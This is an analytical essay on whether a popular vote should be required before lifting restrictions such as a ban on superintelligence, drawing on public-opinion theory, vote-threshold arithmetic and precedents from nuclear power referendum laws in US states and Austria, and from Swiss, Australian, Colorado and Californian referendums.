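A change that needs a popular vote usually needs other approvals too. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before the existing rule can change. Adding a veto player can narrow the range of possible changes or leave it the same, but cannot widen it.

Take the same scale, with the existing rule at 1 and the median voter at 3, and add some imaginary bodies that must also consent:

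| Body | Preferred point | Loosest rule it would accept | Loosest rule that can now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A president | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| A Senate | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A panel of scientists | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| A foreign government | 1 | 1 | No change |

The president's consent makes no difference here because the public is already stricter. The foreign government is content with the existing rule, so it alone blocks every change. According to *Veto Players*, a textbook chapter on the theory, policies should be more stable when there are more veto players and when their preferences diverge.

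Adding a popular vote to the usual legislative procedure therefore matters only if the public is stricter than Congress and the president. The survey by Lundgren and Tallberg gives some reason to expect this, since affluent professionals cared less about safety than other people did. If the public were looser than Congress, the vote would have no effect, because Congress would still refuse changes that voters would readily approve.

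The Statement on Superintelligence would require the agreement of scientists as well as the public. If scientists were harder to convince, a referendum would add little protection until they agreed, and perhaps not much afterwards, because their agreement would be the best argument for loosening the rule.

### Whether strict rules weaken their own support

So far the public's preferred rule has not changed. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, studied how people's demands respond when policy changes. He compared the public to a thermostat, which turns on the heat when a room is colder than its setting and turns it off when the room is warm enough. People likewise ask for more of a policy when there is less of it than they want. In his notation, the demand for more, R, equals the preferred level of policy, P*, minus the actual level, P, so R falls if P rises and P* does not.

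To test this, Wlezien used surveys that asked Americans whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas. He subtracted the "too much" percentage from the "too little" percentage to get net support for more spending, and compared changes in that figure with the amounts Congress appropriated from 1977 to 1991.

Each 1% increase in defence appropriations after inflation lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.7 points. The estimate rests on just 15 yearly observations, but leaving out the two years with the largest increases reduced it only to 2.46 points.

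On social spending the response was far weaker, at 0.18 points for each 1% increase in the total for five areas. When Wlezien looked at each area's budget separately, he found a clear response only for welfare. His explanation is that people hear less about these budgets. *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States* (Pacheco, 2013) found that support for more state spending on education and welfare also fell as that spending rose, and that the response depended on how prominent the issue was. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka argued that people learn from news coverage which way policy is moving, and that the public as a whole responds, including people who follow politics less closely.

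The most common polling question about AI measures the gap between the rules people want and the rules they think they have. Two thirds of Americans say the government has done too little to regulate AI. Suppose the current rules are at 9 on a scale of looseness and the median voter wants 3. Most people will call for more regulation. If Congress then passes a ban at 1, the same people will want somewhat less, even though none of them has changed their mind about the best rule. Large majorities could therefore favor more regulation today and still favor loosening a strict law later.

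However, falling demand for more regulation doesn't by itself mean that voters would approve looser rules. If Congress moved the rules from 9 to 4, people would ask for further regulation less urgently, but they would still vote against going back to 9. Strict rules create a majority for loosening only if they go past what the median voter wants.

People also have to notice the rules' effects. A limit on the computing power used to train new systems would mostly keep new products from appearing, and few voters would miss products they had never seen. They might notice if a chatbot they used every day stopped improving while foreign ones got better. Support for a restriction could therefore last for years because its drawbacks were hard to see, then drop when a popular foreign product made them obvious.

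The preferred level can change too. In Wlezien's data, a 10-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union increased net support for defence spending by 6.6 points in the same year and another 6 the next. A serious AI accident might similarly raise demand for regulation, which could easily outweigh any fatigue with existing rules.

Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostat model fits only partisan issues, while opinion on issues of cultural change follows long trends. It isn't clear which kind of issue AI will be. Majorities of both parties want more regulation, but Democrats and Republicans have already swapped places on whether they trust the government to provide it. If attitudes to AI follow a long trend, that trend would be a better predictor of a vote in 20 years than the strictness of the law.

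Wlezien and Pacheco tested the thermostat model on public spending, not on rules for a technology. Wlezien chose budgets because they give a clear yearly record of policy, and there is no similar measure of how strict AI rules are. The closest category to technology policy in his surveys was space exploration, which he left out of the main analysis, partly because he had no good way to estimate how much of it the public wanted. Any prediction about AI therefore relies on an analogy with areas where policy is easier to measure.

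### Simple majority or two thirds, and who may call a vote

A two-thirds requirement makes loosening harder, but it also limits what a proposer can get. Suppose that voters' preferred rules are spread evenly between 0 and 6, which keeps the median voter at 3. To win two thirds of the vote, a proposal must satisfy the voter at 2, because a third of the electorate is stricter than she is. The loosest proposals that can pass are then:

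| Existing rule | With a simple majority | With two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | No change |
| 3 | No change | No change |

When the existing rule is at 1, the median voter gets exactly what she wants under a two-thirds requirement, and a much looser result under a simple majority. When the existing rule is at 2, the two-thirds requirement blocks a change to 3 that most people would welcome. A high threshold therefore suits a country that starts from a near-total ban better than one that starts from moderate limits. The two-thirds requirement would also have blocked Rodrik's reform even if all 100 voters had known how they would fare.

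The power to call a vote can matter as much as the threshold. If only the government can call one, it can keep the restriction in place by never holding a vote, whatever the public thinks. If AI companies can force a vote by collecting signatures, they control the wording and can propose the loosest rule likely to pass. The best protection against this is to let rival groups put competing proposals on the same ballot. A proposal at 5 would then lose to one at 4, and that would lose to one at 3, if voters could compare them in pairs or rank them. If voters could only pick one, supporters of loosening might split their votes.

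### How a yearly chance becomes a wait

If a country votes every year and the chance of approval is p each time, the average wait is 1/p years. A chance of 5% a year gives 20 years. The average hides a wide spread:

| Chance of approval each year | Average wait | Approval more likely than not by | Chance of no approval in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | Year 69 | 82% |
| 5% | 20 years | Year 14 | 36% |
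| 20% | 5 years | Year 4 | 1% |

With a vote only every four years and the same 5% chance each time, the average wait would be 80 years.

These figures assume that the chance never changes and each result is independent of the one before, and neither is likely. If the same voters face the same proposal with the same information, they will probably give the same answer, as Fernandez and Rodrik argued, and holding more votes will do little to shorten the wait. If evidence on safety keeps improving, the wait could be much shorter. A chance that starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point a year gives an average wait of about 12 years.

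The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance of approval is known. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that voters will never approve and that they have a 10% chance of approving each year. The chance of approval in the first year is then 5%, but the expected wait is not 20 years, because there is a 50% chance that approval never comes. Each refusal gradually raises the probability of a permanent veto, to about 74% after ten refusals and 89% after twenty. A government that gave up after ten would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

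Repeated votes help supporters of loosening when the decision can't be undone, because they need to win only once. Fernandez and Rodrik expected bad reforms to fail eventually because voters could repeal them. But if one approval leads a company to build a system that nobody can control, repealing the approval won't restore control. If supporters have a 5% chance of winning each year, they have a 64% chance of winning at least once in 20 years, possibly in an unusual year with low turnout.

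A law could guard against this by requiring approval in two successive years. If each annual vote had an independent 5% chance of passing, that would raise the average wait from 20 years to 420. The real increase would be far smaller, because an electorate that has just voted yes is likely to do so again. A second vote would still block some approvals that came from a passing mood.

### Expiry dates and trials

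An expiry date reverses the default. If the restriction lapses after a set period, such as ten years, unless voters renew it, a public that cannot agree ends up with no restriction instead of a permanent one. The effect on cautious voters is harder to predict. In a hypothetical electorate, 40% want strict limits, 35% want loose ones and 25% are unsure. If the unsure vote to keep the limits they are used to, renewal passes with 65% of the vote. If they vote no because they distrust whatever is on the ballot, it fails with 40%.

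In the 1970s, members of Congress wanted federal programmes to lapse unless Congress reviewed and renewed them every five years. They aimed to eliminate wasteful programmes, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that the change might strengthen the agencies that ran them, because Congress would accept an inflated budget rather than let an essential programme end. An expiry date on AI restrictions would similarly shift the advantage to whoever wrote the renewal. If the alternative was no limits at all, a median voter who wanted 3 would accept anything on the scale, even a complete ban. An expiry date could therefore produce a stricter rule than a permanent restriction would, if cautious people wrote the renewal.

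A reversible trial before the vote addresses the problem Fernandez and Rodrik identified, because it shows people how they would fare. After a trial of Rodrik's reform, all 51 winners would know that they gain from it and could approve it by 51 to 49. But Fernandez and Rodrik also showed that voters may refuse a temporary reform when they would have accepted a permanent one. Workers have to pay for retraining at the start, and a short trial may end before they have earned the money back. A longer trial is therefore easier to accept, but it also gives people more time to become dependent on the change, as Ciccone would expect.

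Somebody other than the voters may therefore have to start the trial, as Stockholm's politicians did before the city voted on its road charge. A popular-mandate requirement would make this illegal unless the law exempted trials. If it did, companies would have a strong incentive to describe whatever they wanted to build as a trial. The law would have to limit the number of users and the length of the trial, and specify in advance who could stop it.

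Such limits are practical for an AI system that reads scans in a few hospitals, because the hospitals can switch it off and patients can see whether it shortened their wait. A trial of superintelligence might be irreversible, and if the people who fear it most are right, nobody could hold the vote afterwards.

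## Nuclear power laws that require a popular vote

Four American states have at some point barred new nuclear power plants unless the state's voters approve them. These laws are the closest precedent for a popular-mandate requirement on AI, because they restrict a technology that many people fear and let the public decide whether to allow it. They have been in force for a combined total of about 175 years without leading to a vote on a proposed plant. Ballotpedia's *Nuclear energy ballot measures* lists dozens of state votes on reactors, uranium and radioactive waste since 1976, but none in which voters in these four states decided whether to approve a new plant.

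| State | Who adopted the rule | What voters must approve | What has to come first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | Voters, 1978 | A state certificate for any nuclear facility of 50 megawatts or more | A decision by the state regulator to issue the certificate | Repealed by the legislature in 2021 |
| Oregon | Voters, 1980 | A site certificate for any nuclear plant | A finding that a federally licensed waste repository exists | In force |
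| Massachusetts | Voters, 1982 | Any new nuclear plant or low-level waste site | For a plant, five findings by the legislature, one of them on waste disposal | In force, but the House has voted to repeal it |
| Maine | Legislature, 1983 | Construction of a plant at a named location | A separate condition on waste disposal | In force |

### Conditions that come before the vote

The Massachusetts law won 67.5% of the vote in 1982, according to the Athol Daily News. Before voters can consider a new plant, the legislature must find that it is the best way to meet the state's energy needs and that a federally licensed facility exists to dispose of its high-level waste, according to the official summary in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *1982*. The legislature must also find that there is an approved emergency plan, standards for radioactive pollution, and a proven technology for dismantling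 the plant. The proposal then goes on the ballot, where it needs a simple majority.

The finding on waste has been enough to prevent any vote. High-level waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, and the federal government is responsible for finding somewhere to bury it. All its attempts have failed so far, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *New England states put aside differences to talk nuclear strategy* (2026), and plant operators keep the waste in steel and concrete casks beside their reactors. Regardless of public support, Massachusetts legislators could not have put a plant on the ballot without first changing the law.

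Oregon's Measure 7 of 1980 also requires a finding before the vote. The council that licenses power plants must first find that the federal government has licensed an adequate waste repository. It then submits the proposed certificate to voters at the next statewide general election, according to Public.Law's *ORS 469.597*.

The measure also made it hard to raise money for new plants. In *Opinion No. 81-59* (1981), the Oregon Attorney General advised that regulators could not let a utility issue stocks or bonds for a new plant in Oregon until the council had made its finding on waste. Utilities could still finance plants in other states, and opponents of Measure 7 had warned voters that it would send new plants to neighbouring Washington.

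Maine's legislators adopted their referendum requirement for nuclear plants in response to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to *Bill removing referendum requirement for nuclear plants fails early test* (Mistler, 2025). *MRS Title 35-A, §4302. Referendum* (Maine Legislature, 2025) prescribes the ballot question, which names the proposed location. It requires approval by "a majority of the legal voters". Officials would presumably count only the people who voted. If the phrase covered everyone entitled to vote, a plant would need 83% of the vote at 60% turnout.

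In 1976, Montana voters rejected, by 59% to 41%, an initiative to require the legislature's approval for new nuclear plants, according to Ballotpedia's *Montana Legislative Approval for Nuclear Facilities, I-71 (1976)*. In 1978, a few months before the Three Mile Island accident, 65% voted to require voters' approval for nuclear plants, according to *Don’t Overturn a Citizen Initiative!* (2021) by the Montana Environmental Information Center, an advocacy group. Voters may have trusted themselves more than their legislators, but opinion on nuclear power may also have shifted between the two votes.

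The lack of votes in Massachusetts and Oregon does not show what voters would have decided. Similarly, if scientists never reached the consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, its prohibition would remain without the public ever having refused to lift it.

### How a vote can block a plant without taking place

A required vote can by itself stop companies from applying. Suppose a company must spend $200 million on designs, studies and legal work before voters decide. It would earn $1 billion from a finished plant, and it has a 50% chance of satisfying regulators and lenders. Without a vote, it expects to gain $300 million (0.5 × 1,000 − 200), so it applies. If it must also win a vote and puts its chances at 30%, it expects to lose $50 million (0.5 × 0.3 × 1,000 − 200), so it doesn't apply.

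In this example, the company applies only if it thinks it has at least a 40% chance of winning the vote, so voters who would have approved three in ten such plants never vote on any. The requirement is then effectively a veto, and nobody learns which plants the public would have accepted. Similarly, in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, a rejected reform leaves voters as uncertain as before.

Holding the vote earlier would help. If the company could seek approval after spending only $10 million, a 30% chance of winning would give it an expected gain of $83 million. But voters would have to decide before regulators had examined the plant. Reagan Paul, the Republican who sponsored a 2025 bill to repeal Maine's referendum requirement, has already complained that it lets interest groups defeat projects before regulators have vetted them.

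The prospect of a vote would probably deter AI companies less than nuclear developers. A nuclear plant is a marginal investment even in good conditions, whereas the companies trying to build superintelligence expect enormous profits from it. If the payoff in the example were $100 billion instead of $1 billion, a 0.4% chance of winning the vote would justify spending the same $200 million. These companies would be more likely to keep applying and to spend heavily on the campaign.

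### The attempt to repeal the Massachusetts law

Maura Healey, the Democratic governor of Massachusetts, proposed repealing the 1982 law in May 2025 in a bill to reduce energy costs. The House passed its version on February 26, 2026, according to Community Action Works, an environmental group that wants to keep the law. Barnes (2026) reports in *Repeal of 1982 nuclear law gaining traction on Beacon Hill* that the repeal was a single line in a document of more than 100 pages.

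Hadley Luddy, a Democratic representative from Cape Cod, co-sponsored an amendment to remove the line repealing the referendum requirement. When the amendment failed, she voted for the bill anyway. Including the repeal in a bill meant to make energy cheaper makes it easier to pass, because legislators who want to keep the referendum may be unwilling to vote against the whole bill.

On July 1, the Senate passed its own version by 32 votes to 8 and kept the referendum. The 32 senators were voting on a large energy package (Progressive Mass, *The MA Senate Votes 32-8 for Its Energy Bill*, 2026), so the margin is weak evidence of support for the referendum, though the Plymouth Independent described them as having rejected Healey's idea. For the same reason, the House's vote is weak evidence of support for repeal.

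Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on one text. The Chelsea Record's *Governor Healey Lays out Energy Affordability Priorities* (2026) reports that Healey wrote to them in August to urge quick action. Banker & Tradesman's *Campaign to Resurrect Nuclear Power in Mass. Deserves to Succeed*, a column in favour of repeal, noted that repeal could still return through bargaining over other parts of the bill.

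Negotiators had not reached an agreement by late November. *‘We’re at a sensitive moment’* (Wolman, 2026) reported that leading negotiators were warning that the talks could fail. Canary Media's *Time is running out for Massachusetts’ big energy affordability bill* gives their deadline as January 5, 2027. NEPM's *Power moves and penny pinches* reported that the governor's side was still pushing for repeal at the end of November and had produced a state blueprint for new kinds of reactor. If the talks fail, the 1982 law stays in force.

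Supporters of repeal say the referendum requirement amounts to a ban because it discourages companies from considering Massachusetts. The Healey administration wants the option of small modular reactors, which manufacturers would assemble in factories and which would need less land than older designs. Tim Cahill, who heads a chamber of commerce south of Boston, thinks two of them could replace the output of the Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, which closed in 2019.

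Julian Cyr, a Democratic senator who helped lead the effort to keep the referendum, replied that even without it, companies would be very unlikely to build small reactors in Massachusetts because of the state's strict health and safety laws. He added that the Senate had no interest in weakening those laws. If he is right, repealing the referendum would probably change little, but keeping it would also add little protection, since voters would be unlikely to have a reactor to reject.

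Holtec International, which owns the Pilgrim site, gave Cyr some support. Its spokesman, Patrick O'Brien, told the Plymouth Independent that repeal alone would leave Massachusetts behind many other states, because a company needs confidence that a state will support a multibillion-dollar project through several administrations. Holtec has an interest in how people see its plans for Plymouth, but if the law were the main obstacle, O'Brien would have had little reason to play it down.

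Both sides have mostly argued about the vote, but the bill would repeal the whole 1982 law. Its most important legal effect may be removing the finding on waste. If legislators abolished only the referendum and kept the five findings, a new plant would still be impossible until the federal government licensed a place to put its waste. A proposed plant could finally go to a vote if they abolished only the waste finding.

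Diane Turco, who directs the campaign group Cape Downwinders, called the repeal undemocratic and asked for a permanent disposal site and adequate emergency plans. The law already contains similar conditions. A bargain over local consent may also be possible. The administration says it would prioritize communities that want a reactor, and Dylan Fernandes, one of the 32 senators, says he does not object to such communities pursuing one. Neither has proposed replacing the statewide vote with a local one.

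### Whether the vote kept reactors away

The lack of new reactors in the four states with voter-approval laws proves little about those laws, because hardly any state has built one. The two that Georgia completed at its Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 were the first new American reactors in more than 30 years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). That description leaves out reactors begun much earlier, such as one in Tennessee that was started in the 1970s and entered service in 2016. The department counts 16 states that have restricted nuclear power since the 1970s. Of the other 34, only Georgia both began and completed reactors in those 30 years. If the four states had been as likely to build as those 34, the expected number of them to do so would have been 4/34, or about 0.12.

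Applications are a better test, since the referendum requirement is supposed to deter companies from applying. Between 2007 and 2009, companies applied to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission for licences to build 28 reactors in 14 states. The table groups all 50 states by whether they had working reactors in 2007 and whether they restricted new ones. New York counts as unrestricted because its ban covers only Long Island.

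| States in 2007 | Number | With at least one application in 2007–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Working reactors, no statewide restriction | 23 | 14 |
| Working reactors, a statewide restriction but no popular vote | 7 | 0 |
| Working reactors, popular vote required (Massachusetts) | 1 | 0 |
| No working reactors (including Maine, Montana and Oregon) | 19 | 0 |

If companies had chosen 14 of the 31 states with working reactors at random for their applications, the chance of missing all eight restricted states would have been about 0.3%. So the restrictions, or the hostile politics that had produced them, probably kept companies away. Some companies still sought preliminary site permits in Illinois and New Jersey.

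This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of a popular vote, because Massachusetts, the only one of the eight states that required one, also had a waste condition like those in several of the others. Maine, Montana and Oregon provide even less evidence, because companies applied only in states that already had working reactors. Montana's environmental regulator said in 2021 that it had never seen an application for a nuclear facility, according to Missoula Current's *Nuclear energy on the radar in Montana Legislature*. The same was probably true of most sparsely populated states with cheap coal.

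Cost was a bigger obstacle than any state law. Companies have finished only two of the 28 reactors, both at Vogtle, which went $17 billion over budget. Of the 14 states that drew applications, 13 got no new reactor from them. The 1982 law may therefore have discouraged an application in Massachusetts, but it probably didn't prevent a power plant from being built there.

New Hampshire shares a regional power grid with Massachusetts, already has a reactor and does not require a vote, but it also drew no application in those years. Its Seabrook plant bankrupted the utility that set out to build it. Thomas Barrasso, the state's director of energy innovation, said at a conference this autumn that New Hampshire wanted to be "the Nth of a kind" rather than the first to try a new design. John Parsons of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said at the same conference that small modular reactors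 were still far from ready to supply the grid.

The referendum could matter more if small reactors become cheap. Holtec wants to build them in Michigan, Tennessee, New Jersey and Utah. Michigan, Tennessee and Utah are not among the department's 16 states, and New Jersey lifted its restriction this year. A company with several willing states to choose from can easily avoid one that requires it to win a popular vote first.

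### Repeal by legislatures

Every state that has lifted its restrictions on nuclear power did so through its legislature, without a popular vote. Wisconsin was first, in 2016, followed by Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia. Kaufman's *States are lifting bans on nuclear power* reports that Illinois completed its repeal in January 2026, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* lists New Jersey as another state that has lifted its restrictions.

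| Type of restriction | States that had one | States that have fully repealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote required | 4 | 1 (Montana) |
| Other restrictions | 12 | 5 (Illinois, Kentucky, New Jersey, West Virginia, Wisconsin) |

The record is too thin to show that a requirement for a popular vote is harder to abolish, though it might seem so because legislators would be taking a right away from their own voters. If six repeals were spread at random over the 16 states, the four states with a popular vote would have at most one repeal about half the time.

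Legislatures could also loosen the other restrictions in stages. Illinois allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts in 2023 and removed the limit just over two years later. Connecticut made an exception in 2022 for the site of its one working plant. A legislature can easily try partial changes like these, whereas a law that puts every plant to a statewide vote leaves no obvious way to start small.

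Montana's repeal took two attempts. In 2011, a state House committee rejected a nearly identical bill 11 to 5, and some Republicans objected to bypassing voters. In 2021, the House passed House Bill 273 68 to 32, almost entirely along party lines. The Senate approved it in April, and it became law on May 7, according to Plural Policy's *HB 273* (2021).

The bill's sponsor, Derek Skees, said that voters had not understood what they were approving in 1978, a time "when they thought disco was good music". He also argued that elected representatives should decide, as Montana Public Radio's *House Committee Considers Removing Voter Approval Requirement For Proposed Nuclear Power Projects* (2021) reports. His first point has some merit, since a Montanan had to be at least 61 in 2021 to have voted on the rule. But it supports asking voters again, which Skees's bill did not do.

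Skees told the House that the bill did "one thing and one thing only", but it also removed special safety requirements and strict liability for the owners of nuclear facilities, according to Ballotpedia's *Montana Voter Approval for Nuclear Facilities Referendum (2022)*. Opponents needed 25,468 valid signatures to force a referendum on the repeal. They filed their first petition in May 2021, but the state did not clear a version for circulation until September 15. On November 2, the secretary of state announced that they had fallen short.

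Legislators could do this because the initiative had created an ordinary law, which a later legislature can repeal by majority vote. The same is true in Massachusetts and Oregon. A popular vote requirement therefore protects a rule only to the extent that the requirement itself is hard to repeal. If Congress required a referendum before anyone could lift a ban on superintelligence, a later Congress could repeal both the requirement and the ban. A constitutional requirement would be much harder both to remove and to adopt.

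A 2023 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have abolished both the waste condition and the vote on each plant if voters approved the change at the next general election. A 2025 bill would have repealed both outright. Neither became law, and DSIRE's *Nuclear Energy Restrictions* (2026) still listed both conditions in April 2026. The 2023 bill shows how supporters of loosening could give the public a say without requiring every company to win a separate vote.

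### Public opinion while the laws stayed in place

National support for nuclear power has recovered without leading to a vote in any of these states. Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. Support was 57% in the first year and 62% in 2010. It fell to 44% in 2016, then recovered to 61% in 2025. Kaufman cites Pew and Gallup polls as showing the highest support in years, with majorities in both parties favouring more nuclear power.

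Wisconsin lifted its restriction in 2016, when support for nuclear power in Gallup's series was at its lowest. Massachusetts, Maine and Oregon kept theirs both then and when support was above 60%. Changes in the law have depended at least as much on which party controlled the legislature and how worried legislators were about electricity supply as on public opinion.

If Massachusetts voters shared the views of the 2025 national sample, a new plant could win a simple majority there, but not two thirds. However, it is easier to approve of nuclear energy in general than of a reactor in Plymouth, as the rapid growth of local opposition to data centres suggests. No vote has tested this, but politicians seem to expect a defeat. The Plymouth Independent reports that many consider the referendum an insurmountable obstacle because of voters' feelings about nuclear power.

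Between 1980 and 1992, campaigners in Massachusetts, Maine and Oregon put eight measures on the ballot to close operating plants, and all eight failed. The Massachusetts measure, in 1988, lost by about two to one, six years after a similar majority had voted to require a popular vote on new plants. Many voters must have wanted a veto over new reactors but been content to keep the existing ones. Similarly, people could defend the AI systems they use at work but refuse permission for more capable ones.

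### Austria's vote on a finished plant

Austria held a referendum on whether to allow nuclear power on November 5, 1978, after it had already built a plant. The reactor, at Zwentendorf on the Danube northwest of Vienna, was ready to start. The no side won with 50.5% of the vote, a lead of about 30,000 out of 3.2 million, and the plant did not open.

The Austrian vote was partly a judgement on the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. This gave conservatives who supported nuclear power a reason to vote against the reactor. Kreisky stayed in office and won a larger majority in the election six months later, so evidently many Austrians who voted against the reactor still wanted him as chancellor. Any government that asked voters to loosen restrictions on AI would similarly risk losing the vote for reasons unrelated to AI.

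No law required Kreisky to hold the referendum, so it was not strictly a popular-mandate requirement. Parliament still treated the result as binding beyond Zwentendorf, and in December 1978 it unanimously banned generating electricity by nuclear fission anywhere in Austria. Supporters of the plant failed to get the ban lifted in 1985, and the Chernobyl explosion the following year ended any realistic chance of trying again. In 1999, parliament added the ban to the constitution.

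In 1978, voters refused by less than one percentage point to open a single nuclear plant. The vote led to a ban on all nuclear plants, which is still in force 48 years later. Had voters approved the plant, a later parliament could have closed it.

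## How often voters approve change where their approval is required

The nuclear laws have hardly ever led to a vote, but other requirements for voter approval have led to hundreds. Approval rates range from fewer than two in ten to more than seven in ten, so voters have no general tendency to accept or reject change.

### Switzerland, Australia and Colorado

Swiss voters must approve every change to their federal constitution. They also vote on an ordinary law if its opponents collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days, and on a constitutional amendment proposed by citizens if its supporters collect 100,000 signatures. The Swiss figures below come from the Federal Statistical Office (2024).

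| System | Who puts the change to voters | Period | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss mandatory referendums | Parliament | 1848–2024 | 176 of 242 | 73% |
| Swiss optional referendums | Opponents of a law | 1874–2024 | 123 of 210 | 59% |
| Swiss popular initiatives | Groups of citizens | 1891–2024 | 26 of 234 | 11% |
| Australian constitutional referendums | The federal parliament | 1906–2023 | 8 of 45 | 18% |

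The 242 mandatory votes include some on counter-proposals, which parliament writes as alternatives to citizens' initiatives. Voters approved 75% of the other 226, according to the Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024).

Both countries require a double majority for constitutional change. In Switzerland, a proposal needs a majority of voters nationally and in most of the cantons, the country's 26 member states (Le News, *Swiss votes initiatives and referenda a guide*, 2025). In Australia, it needs a majority nationally and in at least four of the six states. The state requirement has defeated five Australian proposals that most voters supported. Without it, still only 13 of the 45 proposals (29%) would have passed.

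Agreement among politicians probably explains more of the difference. The largest Swiss parties have governed together for most of the period since 1959, so constitutional changes usually reach voters with broad backing. Australian governments have often sent proposals to voters over the opposition's objections, and none has passed when a major party firmly opposed it. If only one American party supported a proposal to loosen AI rules, it would more closely resemble the failed Australian proposals.

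Turnout may matter too. In Switzerland, people with little interest in a question can stay home, and turnout in the popular votes of 2023 averaged 42.5%. Australia makes voting compulsory, so such people have to choose, and some of them probably choose what they already have. In 2023, opponents of a proposed advisory body for Indigenous Australians used the slogan "If you don't know, vote no", and 60% of voters rejected the proposal.

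Australian governments have had little success putting failed proposals to voters again. A proposal to hold elections for both houses of parliament on the same day failed in 1974, 1977 and 1984. It narrowly missed a national majority in 1974, then won 62% of the vote in 1977 and just under 51% in 1984, but it never carried enough states.

In 1992, Colorado voters amended the state constitution to require the state and its local governments to win a vote before raising taxes. By a rough count, voters approved about a third of the twenty or so statewide tax increases proposed between 1993 and 2025. Those that passed fell on fairly small groups, such as smokers, marijuana buyers, gun buyers and households with incomes above $300,000. Voters rejected larger increases for schools or roads in 2011, 2013 and 2018, and have never approved a statewide increase in the general income or sales tax rate.

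Local governments have done better, winning well over half of the tax votes they have held. The amendment also requires governments to refund revenue above a set limit unless voters let them keep it, and nearly all of Colorado's 178 school districts have won that permission. Parents can more easily see what a school district would do with the money than what the state would do.

In 2005, 52% of Colorado voters let the state keep its surplus revenue for five years, under a measure that also raised the revenue limit for later years. In 2019, about 54% voted against letting it keep the surplus permanently. Fernandez and Rodrik's model allows for voters who reject a temporary reform but would accept a permanent one. Colorado's two votes show the opposite pattern, although the economy and the politics had changed in the 14 years between them.

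The amendment also limits how politicians can word ballot questions. A question about a state tax must begin "Shall state taxes be increased", followed by the amount in dollars. Legislators responded by relying more on fees, which needed no vote, and in 2020 voters extended the requirement to large new programmes that fees pay for. A law on AI would face similar evasion. If it required a vote before anyone could train a model above a certain size, companies would look for ways to get the same capability from smaller ones.

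### Which proposals reach the ballot

A high approval rate can overstate how permissive voters are, because politicians avoid holding votes they expect to lose. Suppose an electorate would approve 30 of 100 possible changes. A government that predicts each result correctly nine times in ten, and holds only the votes it expects to win, would hold votes on 27 of the 30 changes that voters support and 7 of the 70 that they oppose. It would win 27 of these 34 votes, or 79%, even though voters oppose 70% of the possible changes.

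Swiss mandatory referendums probably have this bias, since members of parliament can drop or soften amendments they expect voters to reject. Optional referendums have the opposite bias, because opponents spend money on collecting signatures mainly when they think they can win, and most laws take effect without a challenge. The 59% approval rate therefore covers unusually controversial laws, and voters would presumably have accepted many of the unchallenged ones. Citizens' initiatives tend to contain ideas that parliament has already declined to adopt, which helps explain why so few pass.

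The same electorate approves 73% of one kind of proposal and 11% of another. Voters might likewise approve a large share of proposals to loosen AI rules if the government alone could call votes, and a smaller share if companies could force them.

American votes on buying land to keep it undeveloped also pass often. *Appearance and passage of open space referenda* (2015) counts 2,299 of them since 1988, of which 1,740 (76%) passed. Places where residents dislike sprawl are more likely to hold such a vote, so the rate is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere. Researchers can try to correct for this by estimating which places hold votes before estimating which votes pass. Howell-Moroney (2004), in *What Are the Determinants of Open-Space Ballot Measures?*, applied this kind of check to an earlier study and found bias so severe that none of the factors the study had credited with influencing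 these votes had a detectable effect.

Officials can also choose the date of a vote and, occasionally, the voters. *When Voters Make Laws* (Garrett and McCubbins, 2008) describes how local governments in the United States schedule votes on borrowing for elections in which they expect supporters to turn out. In 2006, a hospital district near San Diego twice failed to win permission to borrow money for its buildings. It needed two thirds of the vote, and its second attempt won about 65%. The district then considered extending its boundaries to take in residents who seemed more likely to vote yes. The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't define an electorate, so it would leave a government plenty of room to choose who votes.

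In theory, when a proposal needs a smaller share of the vote to pass, whoever writes it can ask for more. California's experience fits this theory. In 2000, the state lowered the share of the vote that school districts need for most borrowing to 55%, from two thirds. Districts then proposed larger loans and won more often, and the amount voters approved more than doubled.

### Development votes in California

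The best evidence that a required vote can lead to bargaining comes from Californian cities where residents must approve new development. *Is The Era Of Ballot-Box Zoning Over?* (CP&DR, 2023) reports that about 60 cities require a vote on some projects. These requirements are harder to remove than Montana's nuclear ones were. *Planning by Ballot* (Jordan, 2024) explains that under California law, a city council generally can't repeal a measure that voters adopted, so loosening it takes another popular vote.

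Gerber and Phillips (2004), in *Direct Democracy and Land Use Policy*, studied a sample of Californian communities and found that requiring voter approval for development generally fails to stop it. Developers adapt by changing how they deal with local interest groups and by compensating residents for some of the drawbacks of growth. For example, a city might get a park, a road improvement or protected land in exchange for letting a developer build houses.

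Their earlier research suggests why dealing with interest groups would help. In *Development Ballot Measures, Interest Group Endorsements, and the Political Geography of Growth*, Gerber and Phillips (2003) found that Californians often voted for new development even though many worried about growth, and that interest group endorsements significantly increased support. Few people have time to read a long development agreement, but they can check whether an environmental group they trust supports it. A developer who wins that group over with concessions may therefore win many voters. On AI, the independent scientists whom many people already trust could have a similar influence.

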